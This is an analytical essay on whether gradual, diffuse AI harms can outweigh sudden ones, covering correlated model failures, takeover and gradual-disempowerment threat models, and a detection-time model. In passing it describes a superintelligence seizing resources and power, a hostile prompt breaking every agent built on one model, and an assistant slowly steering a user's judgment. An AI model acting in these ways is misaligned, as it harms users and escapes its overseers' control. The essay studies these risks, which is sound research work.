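# When gradual, spread-out AI harms are worse than sudden, concentrated ones

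## Concentrated and diffuse harm, and why simultaneous harm is usually weighted more

Harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system can come as one event or build up over years. A faulty trading program might wreck a market in an afternoon, while a chatbot that gives slightly bad medical advice might injure a few of its users every week for a decade. People who regulate dangerous technology have often treated sudden harm as more serious, even when the amount of damage is the same, and much writing on AI risk also starts there. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), for instance, focuses its discussion of what would have to go wrong on acute pathways and sets aside gradual disempowerment because it may have a different structure. A smaller group of writers worries more about slow harm because it attracts little attention.

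Concentrated harm here means harm that happens within a short time and that people can recognise as one event. Diffuse harm is spread over time, and usually over many people and places, and no single event reveals it. Disaster researchers make a similar distinction. PreventionWeb, the United Nations' website on disaster risk, separates intensive risk, which comes from severe, infrequent events, from extensive risk, which comes from mild, frequent ones such as local floods and storms. It warns against thinking of extensive risk as merely a minor version of intensive risk. The match with AI is loose, because people can see a flash flood, whereas a diffuse AI harm may involve no visible event.

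### What "diffuse" runs together

A harm can be diffuse in three separate ways. It can be spread over time, spread over many people, or small for each person it affects. For example, a thousand people might die in one day, or a thousand might die over ten years, about two a week. Or ten million people might each lose a day and a half of life, too little for anyone to notice. If each of the thousand would otherwise have lived another forty years, all three cases destroy about 40,000 years of life.

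The two harms have little else in common. The deaths are spread over ten years, but each is a grave harm to the person who dies, and all of them could happen in one town beside one factory. The loss of a day and a half is tiny for each person and spread over a population the size of a large city, yet it could happen all at once, as when a bad batch of something reaches every household in the same week.

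Each property also hides harm from a different observer, so a harm with all three is especially hard to notice. People who watch for sudden jumps miss harm that is spread over time. When harm is spread over many places, each doctor or local official sees one case and no pattern. When it is small, the victims themselves may never know that they lost anything.

People also dispute whether the ten million small losses belong in the comparison. Some people do not accept that slight losses to many can add up to the equivalent of a death. For them, the small losses have no total equal to the deaths, and only the thousand deaths in a day and the thousand deaths over ten years are comparable.

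### One model in many copies

When a product is mass-produced, a tiny risk from each unit can add up to many deaths every year. *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter from the Dutch engineering university TU Delft, gives the example of a car with a one in 100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical fault. With a thousand such cars on the road, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 a year. With ten million, it is 100 a year, although the risk from each car has not changed. Over ten years that makes a thousand deaths, connected only by the design of the car.

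AI developers also sell many copies of one design, but their copies can fail together in a way that cars seldom do. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) uses a comparison of independent and simultaneous failures to define catastrophe. Let N be the number of copies and p the chance that a copy kills one person in a given year. If the copies fail independently, the year's deaths are the sum of N separate draws. The average is N × p, and the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year is from the average, is √(N × p × (1 − p)). If the copies all fail on the same trigger, the year's deaths are a single draw multiplied by N. The average is still N × p, but the standard deviation becomes N × √(p × (1 − p)).

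In the car example, independent failures cause about 100 deaths a year. If one trigger makes every car fail at once, there are no deaths in almost every year, but a one in 100,000 chance each year of ten million deaths. The average is 100 deaths a year in both cases, but the standard deviation rises from 10 to more than 30,000. Rheinberger and Treich call this a mean-preserving spread, a change that keeps the average the same while moving more of the probability to the extremes.

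Real models fall between these poles, and several papers suggest that they are further from independence than one might hope. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how a single hostile prompt or odd input can cause every agent built on the same language model to fail at once, including a backup agent meant to check another. Buying from several companies may not solve this. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), models from different providers pick identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict. In the simulated coordination experiments in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), models with no incentive to agree still made much more similar choices than people did. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studies language-model agents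 in financial markets, even reports that two highly capable models from rival companies are more correlated than two weak models from the same company. The paper leaves open whether this holds outside finance.

The same sharing can produce slow harm. Computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces its formal study to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker separately and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent judgments would. If most employers in a city screen applicants with one model, and the model undervalues a certain kind of applicant, the same people get rejected at firm after firm. The harm has no specific start date and is spread over time and across employers, though each rejected person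 may lose a lot.

When a flaw causes harm depends more on what triggers it than on the flaw itself. A flaw that ordinary use occasionally triggers will cause harm at a low rate wherever the model runs. A flaw that needs a particular input may do nothing for years, until a software update or a widely copied message supplies that input everywhere on the same day. One flaw can also cause harm in both ways. It might cause scattered injuries for years before an attacker learns to trigger it on purpose.

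### The simultaneity premium

The simultaneity premium is the extra weight that people give to harms that happen together, beyond the sum of the harms taken one by one. Some regulators have written it into their rules. Dutch authorities judge a hazardous plant against a limit that TU Delft gives as

chance per year of n or more deaths ≤ C / n^α

where C is one in a thousand and α is 2. An accident that kills ten or more people may have a chance of one in 100,000 a year, and an accident that kills a hundred or more may have a chance of one in ten million. Ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer. Setting α to 1 would remove the premium. The line is a reference point rather than an absolute ban, and officials who let a plant exceed it have to justify doing so. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has a less mathematical version: in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, its guidance on major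 accident hazards, a quoted passage asks that judgments about safety measures reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go."

There are four usual reasons for the premium:

- Responders run out of capacity. In 88 US veterans' hospitals, according to *Association of Intensive Care Unit Patient Load and Demand With Mortality Rates*, COVID-19 patients in intensive care at times of peak demand had nearly twice the risk of death of those treated when demand was low.
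- Losses grow faster than the event. *Demand surge following earthquakes* (2012), from the US Geological Survey, puts the reported rise in losses at 20 to 50%, because repairing the same damage costs more after a large disaster than after a small one.
- Failures spread from one system to another, a danger that *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) links to the reliance of critical functions on a few cloud and model providers.
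- Nobody gets a chance to learn between one harm and the next. In *The high volume of patients admitted during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, a hospital's death rate fell as the months passed, which the researchers put down possibly to experience as well as to lighter pressure; patients who all arrive in the first week get no benefit from that experience.

The hospital evidence is observational, so other differences between busy and quiet periods may explain part of the gap. Still, the general point is hard to dispute. Each of the four reasons describes additional damage. If an analyst has already counted the patients who died because intensive care was full, multiplying the death toll because the deaths came together counts those patients twice. The four reasons justify raising a crude estimate that omits such effects, but they do not show that a death is worse because it happened on the same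 day as others.

The psychologists Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, gave a different argument against putting extra weight on simultaneous deaths. The usual models treated the social cost of an accident with N deaths as a function of N^α, with α above 1. If α is 1.5, for example, one accident that kills a hundred people counts ten times as much as a hundred accidents that kill one each. Slovic and his colleagues saw too little justification for any such formula. They argued that an accident's consequences depend heavily on what it signals about future trouble, and that an accident that hurts hardly anyone can have immense effects if it convinces people that worse ones are coming. This matters for slow harms too, because a harm that involves no distinct event may send no signal.

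### The opposing view is two claims

Li, Jiang and Liu argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) that slow harm is underestimated because it is harder to see. They point out that a dangerous answer from a chatbot can be copied and inspected, while a gradual shift in a user's judgment may leave no such trace. Slow harm is also hard to attribute, because loneliness may be the cause of heavy assistant use rather than its effect, and hard to measure, because an average can conceal a badly affected subgroup. They call this underestimate "trajectory neglect".

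Stronger versions of the view say that diffuse harm is worse than concentrated harm, in one of two senses. The equal-total claim is that a given amount of harm is worse when it is spread out, so a thousand deaths over ten years are worse than a thousand in a day. The larger-total claim is that spread-out harm ends up greater in amount because nothing stops it. On this claim, it is a mistake to compare a thousand gradual deaths with a thousand sudden ones, since a flaw that kills a hundred people a year and goes untraced for 25 years will have killed 2,500.

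#### Evidence for the equal-total claim

The equal-total claim is about values, so the evidence for it is moral arguments and people's stated preferences. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies that asked people to choose between risks with the same expected number of deaths, and found more evidence against an aversion to deaths that happen together than for one. In one of these studies, by Jones-Lee and Loomes, 222 people compared 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground with the same number in separate accidents. The single accident seemed worse to 20% of them, and the separate accidents seemed worse to 67%.

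The economist Thomas Schelling gave an example in which someone might reasonably prefer a risk of simultaneous deaths. A family of four must fly, and one of four aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. If they take separate planes, one member is certain to die and three are certain to grieve. If they fly together, each still has a three in four chance of living, and nobody is left to grieve. Fairness can also favor accepting a risk of simultaneous deaths. Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that, for independent risks, avoiding catastrophe always conflicts with sharing risk equally. If one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, both cannot die. If each instead faces a separate 50% risk, the arrangement is fairer, but there is a one in four chance that both die. Copies of one AI model do not fail independently, so *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*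 (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017), which extends Keeney's result to dependent risks, is more relevant to AI.

The survey evidence is weaker than the Underground figures suggest. The choices were hypothetical, and small changes in wording shift the answers a good deal. In the experiment reported in *Equity and Public Risk* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982), 100 of 118 people chose one certain death in a group of a hundred over an independent 1% risk for every member, but a later replication by other researchers found the opposite preference. People also seem more averse to many deaths at once from a nuclear accident than from a road accident.

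There is another problem with reading these answers as support for the equal-total claim. In one of Rheinberger's own studies, participants said the authorities should be held responsible for repeated small accidents, but attributed rare large ones to chance. Someone who hears "separate accidents" may picture managers who failed to fix a known fault, and may expect more deaths to follow. Their answer then reflects blame, or a guess that the total will grow, and is little evidence of whether spreading out a fixed number of deaths makes them worse.

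Standard economic methods don't support the equal-total claim either. Cost-benefit analysis multiplies expected deaths by a fixed sum per life, so the result is the same whether the deaths happen together or apart. Rheinberger and Treich show that this is also true of the most common formulas for social welfare.

#### Evidence for the larger-total claim

Whether slow, spread-out harms do more damage in total is a factual question, so asking people which deaths are worse cannot settle it. The answer depends on how long a slow harm goes unnoticed, how quickly anyone acts after noticing it, and whether sudden disasters prompt corrections that slow harms do not. Databases of AI incidents give only a lower bound on harm, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), and some harms, such as self-harm connected with conversational AI, are too diffuse, private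 or personal for anyone to report. Surveys and company data have to fill the gap. It is plausible that harms this hard to report last longer, but the difficulty of reporting them does not show that they do.

Someone can accept the larger-total claim and still give extra weight to simultaneous harm. They then have to judge whether the additional years of undetected harm are enough to outweigh the sudden event. Someone can also accept the equal-total claim but think that people usually catch slow harms early, while they are still small.

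Most writers on AI risk do not separate the two claims, one about the total harm and the other about how much weight it deserves. Li and colleagues write that modest effects can become consequential when they persist, which is a claim about the total. They also write that accumulated harms may be less visible "without being less significant", which could be about either. They decline to rank accumulated harms above catastrophes, so they need neither claim in full, but a reader could easily come away believing both. The economists Rheinberger and Treich hold the expected number of deaths constant by definition, so the studies they review provide no evidence on whether a slow harm ends up killing more people than a sudden one.

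## The argument that small AI harms can add up to a catastrophe

The claim that gradual harms can add up to more than sudden ones has a forerunner in writing about the environment. In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon used "slow violence" to mean destruction that happens gradually and out of sight, such as the damage from toxic waste, deforestation and the radiation that lingers after a war. He argued that because people usually picture violence as an event, they overlook most victims of pollution, who tend to be poor and may fall ill decades after the company responsible has gone. He thought part of the problem was that a disaster with no dramatic moment is hard to film or write about, so reporters and politicians move on before anyone counts the deaths.

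Nixon did not argue that slow violence would bring down civilization. Several writers on AI have argued something close to that about AI harms.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a decline so severe that humanity can never recover its potential to thrive. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways in which AI might lead there. On the usual account, which she calls decisive, a single superintelligent system pursues a badly chosen goal. It acquires computers, factories and power stations because they are useful for almost any goal, and it overwhelms everyone who tries to stop it. On her accumulative account, no system is that powerful, and many lesser harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

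1. Many AI systems cause disruptions that are local and, taken singly, nowhere near existential.
2. The disruptions spread along the links between economic, political and military systems.
3. As they spread they amplify each other, so together they do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
4. The accumulated damage erodes society's resilience, meaning its capacity to absorb a shock and correct itself.
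5. Beyond some threshold, a shock that a healthy society would survive sets off failures that spread from system to system.
6. Because the modern world is so interconnected, the collapse is global and nobody can reverse it.

Kasirzadeh draws the process as a jagged line, with partial recoveries along the way and growing fragility overall.

Her example scenario is set in 2040. She calls it the perfect storm MISTER, after the harms it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have hijacked household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks. Governments watch everyone, and people censor themselves. Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's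 wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable markets collapse, and riots spread among people whom years of disinformation have left too distrustful to cooperate. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Kasirzadeh writes that a modest shock could be enough once society is fragile. But a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so the scenario does little to show how much of the damage comes from the earlier erosion. Showing that would require asking how much better a society without the deepfakes, unemployment and distrust would cope with the same attack.

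The attack is also a concentrated harm. If Kasirzadeh is right, much of the danger of slow harms is that they make a later sudden harm worse. Someone who gives extra weight to simultaneous deaths would then have as much reason as anyone else to worry about slow harms.

### Polycrisis and gradual disempowerment

The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives a version of the argument that does not require a trigger. He claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will interact to do much more damage together than they would separately, and that the result will cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. The word "constitute" allows for a catastrophe without a collapse, such as a permanent dictatorship that would destroy humanity's long-term potential even if most people survived.

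Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to keep up with the help of AI tools, and that no AI agent has limitless ambitions. These assumptions are fairly modest, so a reader who finds stories about superintelligence far-fetched can still follow his argument.

He mostly argues that harms interact because some of them reduce society's capacity to deal with all the others. Unemployment and inequality may cause unrest that weakens governments. A stream of attacks may use up the money and attention of the institutions that respond to them. Disinformation may prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is. Rich people hold much of the power to act but may hardly feel the damage, since they can pay for a private hospital if an accident closes a public one. Harms might also interact in specific pairs, for instance if cyberattacks spread the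 knowledge that people need to build weapons, but he relies less on such cases.

Bales sees three routes from there to catastrophe. Power may concentrate in very few hands. Competition may push companies and governments to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, because those that refuse fall behind. And a society in this condition would find it harder to resist an AI system that tried to seize power, so a less capable system might succeed.

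In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, which gives people leverage. A government that depends on its citizens' income tax, for example, has more reason to keep them healthy and fairly content than one that lives on revenue from automated companies. As AI takes over more work and decisions, people lose leverage in every area at once, and a loss in one area makes it harder to defend the others, as when rich firms pay to shape the laws meant to restrain them. This can happen without anyone intending it, and there may be no particular year in which people lose control.

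The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had sketched both kinds of ending in his 2019 blog post *What failure looks like*. In the first half, machine learning makes institutions much better at whatever they can easily measure. A police force, for example, gets better at reducing reported crime, which is easier than reducing actual crime. Over time, people lose the ability to steer toward what they really want. The second half is closer to Kasirzadeh's scenario. AI systems that tend to gain influence become common throughout the economy, and then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack starts a cascade of failures from which people cannot recover.

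All these writers need to explain why nobody would step in during the years of decline. Kulveit's group and Bales point to competition and lost capacity. Li and colleagues emphasize trajectory neglect, which involves problems of salience, attribution and measurement, and they show how these problems arise inside a company. Staff can reproduce a recorded failure and assign it to a team, but that workflow doesn't suit a concern that takes months of observation. Testers can repeatedly score a single answer against a clear target, but to measure a change in users, they have to decide which outcome to track, for how long, and compared with what.

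Li and colleagues give the hypothetical example of someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would approve them all. Yet over many sessions the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and make the alternatives harder to consider. The example does not show how chatbots affect their users in practice. It is easier to accept the paper's narrower conclusion that a sample of harmless answers does not show that a system is safe for years of use.

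### Acts that are negligible one by one

If a thousand companies each contribute a thousandth of a serious harm, it is not obvious that any of them has done wrong. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known treatment of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the difference any single turn makes, but is in agony by the end. In a second case, which Parfit called the Harmless Torturers, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

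Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who switch from each severely hurting one victim to each adding an imperceptible amount of pain to all thousand victims, who suffer as much as before. It is hard to believe that the new method makes the torture acceptable. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone harms nobody. On this view, a company cannot excuse its product by showing that the product's own effect is too small to detect.

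Many philosophers resist adding up tiny harms across different people, and T. M. Scanlon gives an example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A technician at a television station is trapped under equipment that gives him painful shocks, and the only way to free him at once is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks the station should do so however many viewers would be annoyed, because no single viewer's complaint comes close to the technician's.

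Scanlon's reply does not excuse the torturers, because the thousand tiny effects on each victim add up to agony, which gives that victim a very strong complaint. Some AI harms also fall repeatedly on one person, as when the same model rejects a job applicant at firm after firm. Others resemble the viewers' annoyance, because millions of people each lose a little and nobody suffers a severe loss. People who share Scanlon's view can condemn the treatment of the applicant and still deny that the slight losses are equivalent to a catastrophe. Their objection does not apply to the existential version of the argument either, since each person who lives through the collapse of civilization loses a great deal.

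In a 2011 paper, Shelly Kagan denied that the torturers' acts are harmless. He argued that if the victim goes from mild pain to agony, some turn of the switch must change what the victim would report, and each torturer risks being the one who turns it. If there are ten such steps in a thousand turns, each torturer has about a 1% chance of making a given victim noticeably worse off, and with a thousand victims will probably do so for several of them. Julia Nefsky replied that nobody has shown that such steps must exist. If Kagan is right, however, a regulator could hold each company responsible for the expected harm of its own conduct, without a theory of group wrongdoing.

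### Whether the harms interact and whether there is a threshold

The effects of Parfit's switches simply add up. Kasirzadeh's and Bales's arguments both require harms to do more than that, because harms that merely add up might never amount to a catastrophe.

Engineers have good evidence that failures interact in physical networks. When one power station fails, others may have to carry its load and can fail in turn. The evidence that failures interact this way across whole societies is less direct. Bales relies on scholars such as Peter Turchin, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who link rising inequality to unrest and weaker states. Their evidence comes mostly from history before modern AI, so it supports the link between inequality and unrest but leaves open whether AI will increase inequality enough to matter.

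Bales's main example of exhausted institutions is the COVID-19 pandemic, which left Britain's health system with little spare capacity at its peaks. But hospitals ran short because so many patients came at once, which is one of the usual reasons for the simultaneity premium. Harms spread over twenty years may give institutions time to recover in between, so they have to persist and overlap to exhaust anyone. The research on disaster fatigue that Bales also cites fits his argument better, since it concerns communities worn down by a series of disasters.

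Interaction can also reduce harm. Bales grants in a footnote that dramatic AI accidents might lead to careful regulation, which would then limit other harms. He sets this aside because he is describing how things could go badly wrong, which is a reasonable way to build a threat model. As a result, he does not estimate how likely the bad outcome is, and he says he has not shown it to be more likely than not.

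In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, the engineer Hugo Paz (2025) asserts more confidently that feedback amplifies AI harms and that regulation often pushes harm into places where fewer people are watching. Both claims seem plausible, but his working paper offers no data for either.

The evidence for a threshold is weaker still. Nobody has found one for a society under pressure from AI, though some natural systems do have them. A clear lake can abruptly turn murky after years of fertilizer washing into it, and climate scientists study similar tipping points. Kasirzadeh leaves setting a threshold to later work, and says that researchers still need to build models of the feedback and check them against historical data. She also leaves open which warning signs would show that a threshold was near.

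Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, most of them about AI systems that escape human control. They complained of "speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points" and of authors who ignored economic and political conditions. Kasirzadeh does better on the second point because her argument starts from those conditions. She also doesn't calculate her tipping point, which avoids the first complaint but leaves critics with nothing to check.

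Kasirzadeh does answer two related objections. The first is that slow accumulation is too complex to predict. She replies that the complexity is realistic and is a reason to build better monitoring. Her reply is a good reason to study the hypothesis, but it is not evidence that the hypothesis is true. The second objection is that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the world is now far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks spread, but it is a poor example of irreversible damage because world output was back above its 2019 level by 2021.

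If someone accepts that AI systems cause many local disruptions and that these spread, and gives each of the remaining four steps an even chance assuming the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has about a 6% chance of being true. These numbers are only an illustration, but an argument with several doubtful steps can still deserve attention when its conclusion is the loss of civilization. The claim that gradual harms can add up to a larger total than sudden ones needs far fewer of these steps. A harm that continues year after year will outgrow many sudden accidents even if it doesn't interact with other harms or cross a threshold.

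### Whether there is time to adapt

A common objection is that slow harm leaves time to respond. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, observe that new technologies often bring new risks and that society typically adapts to them. In Britain, for instance, the numbers of pedestrian collisions and smokers both rose and later fell. They are trying to persuade governments to prepare and do not claim that slow harms are safe, but their examples give some reason to doubt that small harms will pile up unchecked.

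Bernardi and colleagues also apply the idea to the gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, which they say can happen without anyone intending harm. They suggest that governments could limit automation in high-stakes roles, require audits and human oversight, and remove AI systems that make harmful decisions, much as antitrust agencies break up harmful corporate arrangements. If these measures worked, the process Kulveit's group describes would stop partway.

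In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to expect enough time. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to take decades, because organizations and laws change slowly even when inventions come quickly. If they are right, they argue, gradual social risks are far more important than catastrophic ones such as an AI takeover, whereas Kasirzadeh asks only for equal attention to both. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the gradual risks are existential, and they think her account still depends heavily on attackers such as hackers. They worry instead about ordinary companies and governments that use AI to advance their interests.

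Time helps only if people know that something is wrong. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle that starts when society identifies a risk, then works out possible responses, puts them into practice and measures the results. They acknowledge that identifying risks will be harder for AI than for smoking or climate change, because AI often contributes to harm in more indirect and diffuse ways. Police can count pedestrians hit by cars, but nobody has a comparable count of people whose judgment has slowly worsened. Experiments have tested how well people notice gradual change.

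Detecting these harms may not be enough to stop them. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its effects. They add that some damage may become permanent if left unchecked even for a while. Their example is a labor market disruption that causes political instability, which would be harder to repair than the early job losses.

Defenders of adaptation can fairly reply that slow harm gives people more chances to notice it. An investigator who misses a pattern in the first year may find it in the fifth, whereas a sudden catastrophe may allow no second attempt. But the extra years help only if someone is recording something that the harm would change.

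### Whether training can correct small errors

Christiano made the technical version of this point in 2021, when he defined low-stakes alignment. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much and only average performance over a long period does. Developers can then let a model make mistakes, train it on the new data, and correct it before the damage becomes serious, even if the world changes and the model does badly for a while.

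He gave the idea a mathematical form. Let T be the number of decisions that the model makes, and let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before it has learned from the latest data. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, assuming that every later decision is a good one. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that does what people want, within a fixed multiple of

ρ × k × √T

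The square root makes the average loss per decision shrink over time. If one decision can cause a loss of at most one unit, the delay is 100 decisions, and the fixed multiple is 1, then the formula allows a loss of 100,000 units after a million decisions, a tenth of the worst possible total. After 100 million decisions, it allows a million units, a hundredth of the worst possible total. Mathematicians can prove bounds like this for simple learning problems. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, but nobody has a general proof.

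Christiano assumed low stakes so that he could separately study one part of the alignment problem, which is how to give a model a good objective. He did not offer the assumption as evidence that small errors are harmless. He wrote that even in a world full of safeguards, where every big change had to happen in small pieces over thousands of days, AI could do enormous damage if people did not understand what the pieces were doing. Retraining corrects an error only if something in the training data marks it as an error, and he accepted that for some decisions the evidence might take years to arrive.

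The low-stakes assumption also conflicts with Kasirzadeh's threshold. If resilience had fallen so low that one more decision could start a collapse, that decision would have enormous stakes, ρ would be huge, and the formula would give almost no guarantee. So nobody can use low-stakes training to dismiss her argument without first showing that no such threshold exists.

Another difficulty is that developers retrain each system separately, on the results they can see. An employer can check whether the applicants it hired did well, but it seldom learns what became of those it rejected. If every firm in a city rejects the same capable person, those rejections may never show up as errors in any firm's data, however often the firms retrain their models.

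## A model of when the spread-out harm ends up larger

The total damage from a slow harm depends largely on how long it can continue before anyone can tell it apart from ordinary bad luck. Simple statistics gives a rough estimate of that time. The model below is this report's own illustration. It uses invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to data on AI.

### How long a slow harm can hide

Suppose 10,000 people a month in some country go to hospital because they took a medicine wrongly. This is the background rate, b, at which the harm happens anyway. A popular chatbot then starts giving slightly bad advice about doses, which adds d cases a month, the excess rate. The added cases look like the others, so the only evidence is a rise in the count.

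The count also goes up and down by chance. If the cases happen independently, the standard deviation of a count is about the square root of its average. Over T months, the background produces about b × T cases, give or take √(b × T), and the chatbot adds d × T. The excess is z standard deviations above the expected count when

d × T = z × √(b × T)

Solving for T gives the time it takes for the excess to stand out:

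T = z² × b / d²

By then the chatbot has harmed d × T people, which is

z² × b / d

Because the excess rate is squared in the first formula but not in the second, a chatbot that does harm at half the rate takes four times as long to detect and harms twice as many people before then. The table uses a z of 3, which chance alone would reach in about one count in 740.

| Extra cases a month | Time until the excess stands out | People harmed by then |
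|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3 days | 90 |
| 100 | 9 months | 900 |
| 10 | 75 years | 9,000 |

These are averages, and luck can bring detection forward or push it back.

A sudden harm of the same size is far easier to see. On an ordinary day about 333 people go to hospital for this reason, with a standard deviation of about 18. If a faulty update sent 900 more people there in one day, the count would be about 49 standard deviations above normal, and hospital staff would notice without statistics. The excess from the chatbot that adds 100 cases a month stands out only after nine months, when it has also harmed 900 people.

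The background rate matters as much as the speed. If only 100 people a month had this problem to begin with, ten extra cases a month would stand out after nine months and 90 victims, instead of after 75 years and 9,000 victims. Slow harms are therefore hardest to detect when they add to common misfortunes, such as depression or losing a job.

### Response lag and the life of a product

Let L be the response lag, the number of months between detecting the harm and stopping it. The chatbot goes on harming d people a month during the lag, so the total is

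z² × b / d + d × L

If a regulator takes a year to act after analysts find the problem, the chatbot that adds 10 cases a month harms 9,120 people, the one that adds 100 harms 2,100, and the one that adds 1,000 harms about 12,100, nearly all of them after the problem is found. The total is lowest, at about 2,080, when the chatbot adds roughly 87 cases a month. Harms slower than that do more damage because they take longer to notice, and faster ones do more because more people are harmed during the year before the regulator acts. Acting within a month would cut the total for the fastest harm from about 12,100 to 1,090, but for the slowest only from 9,120 to 9,010.

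The 75 years is unrealistic, since no company is likely to run the same chatbot for that long. If the company withdraws it after ten years, 10 cases a month will have harmed 1,200 people without anyone being able to show it. Over H months, the most harm that can stay below z standard deviations is z × √(b × H), which for ten years and a z of 3 is about 3,300 people, or 27 a month. Slower harms do less total damage because the company withdraws the product before anyone can detect them. If each new version of the chatbot inherits the flaw, however, the harm can continue for twenty or thirty years.

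### How much larger the slow total has to be

So far the model counts every harm equally. To add a simultaneity premium, suppose N simultaneous harms count as N^1.2, while harms arriving one at a time count as one each. The exponent of 1.2 is mild, since the formulas Slovic and his colleagues criticized could use 1.5 or more.

A flow of 10 cases a month for ten years then counts as 1,200. A single event has the same weight when N^1.2 = 1,200, which makes N about 370, so each person harmed in that event counts a little more than three times. The slow flow is worse than any single event that harms fewer people than this. The break-even event is about 113 people with an exponent of 1.5, and about 35 with an exponent of 2, which is as steep as the Dutch limit for hazardous plants.

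This comparison assumes a single event, but there may be several if the authorities patch the symptom and leave the fault in place. Suppose each event has a one in four chance of leading to a lasting fix. On average, four events will then happen before the fix. The slow flow therefore has the same weight as four events of about 116 people each, or 464 in all, with each event counting as 300. The one in four is invented, but the record of past disasters gives some idea of the true figure.

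An event can also frighten people into reforms that prevent other harms. An event that harms 500 people counts as much as about 1,730 separate harms. If the reforms that follow spare 530 people who would otherwise have been harmed one by one, the event is no worse than the slow flow that harms 1,200. So someone who thinks sudden disasters reliably bring reform can accept a premium on concentrated harm and still sometimes prefer the disaster.

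In this model, the equal-total claim fails for any exponent above 1. With an exponent of 1.2, a hundred people harmed together count as about 251, instead of the 100 they would count as if harmed separately. The slow harm is worse only if it harms enough additional people, about 2.5 times as many as a sudden event that harms a hundred, 4 times as many for a thousand, and 6.3 times as many for ten thousand. The equal-total claim holds only if the exponent is below 1, which is roughly what most answers in the London Underground survey implied. With an exponent of 0.9, the slow flow of 1,200 would be as bad as one event that harmed about 2,600.

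Together, the two parts of the model limit the size of the sudden harm that a slow one can outweigh. With an exponent of 1.2, harming the 3,300 people that the chatbot could harm undetected in ten years counts as much as one event that harms about 850. If the background rate were a million a month, the hidden total could reach 33,000, which would count as much as one event that harms about 5,800. A hidden harm could therefore outweigh a large disaster, but not one that killed a million people.

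### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula applies only to harms that can be mistaken for harms with other causes. If the chatbot recommended a made-up drug and people went to hospital after trying to buy it, doctors could trace the cases to it after seeing only a handful, because the background rate for that harm would be zero.

The model also assumes that nobody knows who used the chatbot. If analysts could link hospital records to chatbot use, they could count only users. If users accounted for a tenth of the 10,000 background cases, the background would fall to 1,000, and 100 extra cases a month would be detectable after 27 days and 90 victims instead of nine months and 900. Linking the records is difficult because the chatbot company has the conversations while the hospitals have the diagnoses.

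The opposite problem arises when the records are split up. Suppose cases are spread evenly across a hundred cities that keep separate records. Then 100 extra cases a month means one extra case per city, on top of a background of 100. Each city would need 75 years to notice, and by then the chatbot would have harmed 90,000 people across the country. With pooled records, the cities would notice in nine months.

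Vaccine regulators have partly solved both problems. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, describes the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up with several health plans in 1990. Each plan links its members' vaccinations to their later diagnoses and sends a few weekly counts to a central team, but keeps the personal records itself. The plans cover about nine million people at a time, only around 3% of Americans. In the model, a harm that takes nine months to find in a whole country's records takes about 25 years to find in a 3% sample, so even a good system of this kind is much better at finding large risks than small ones.

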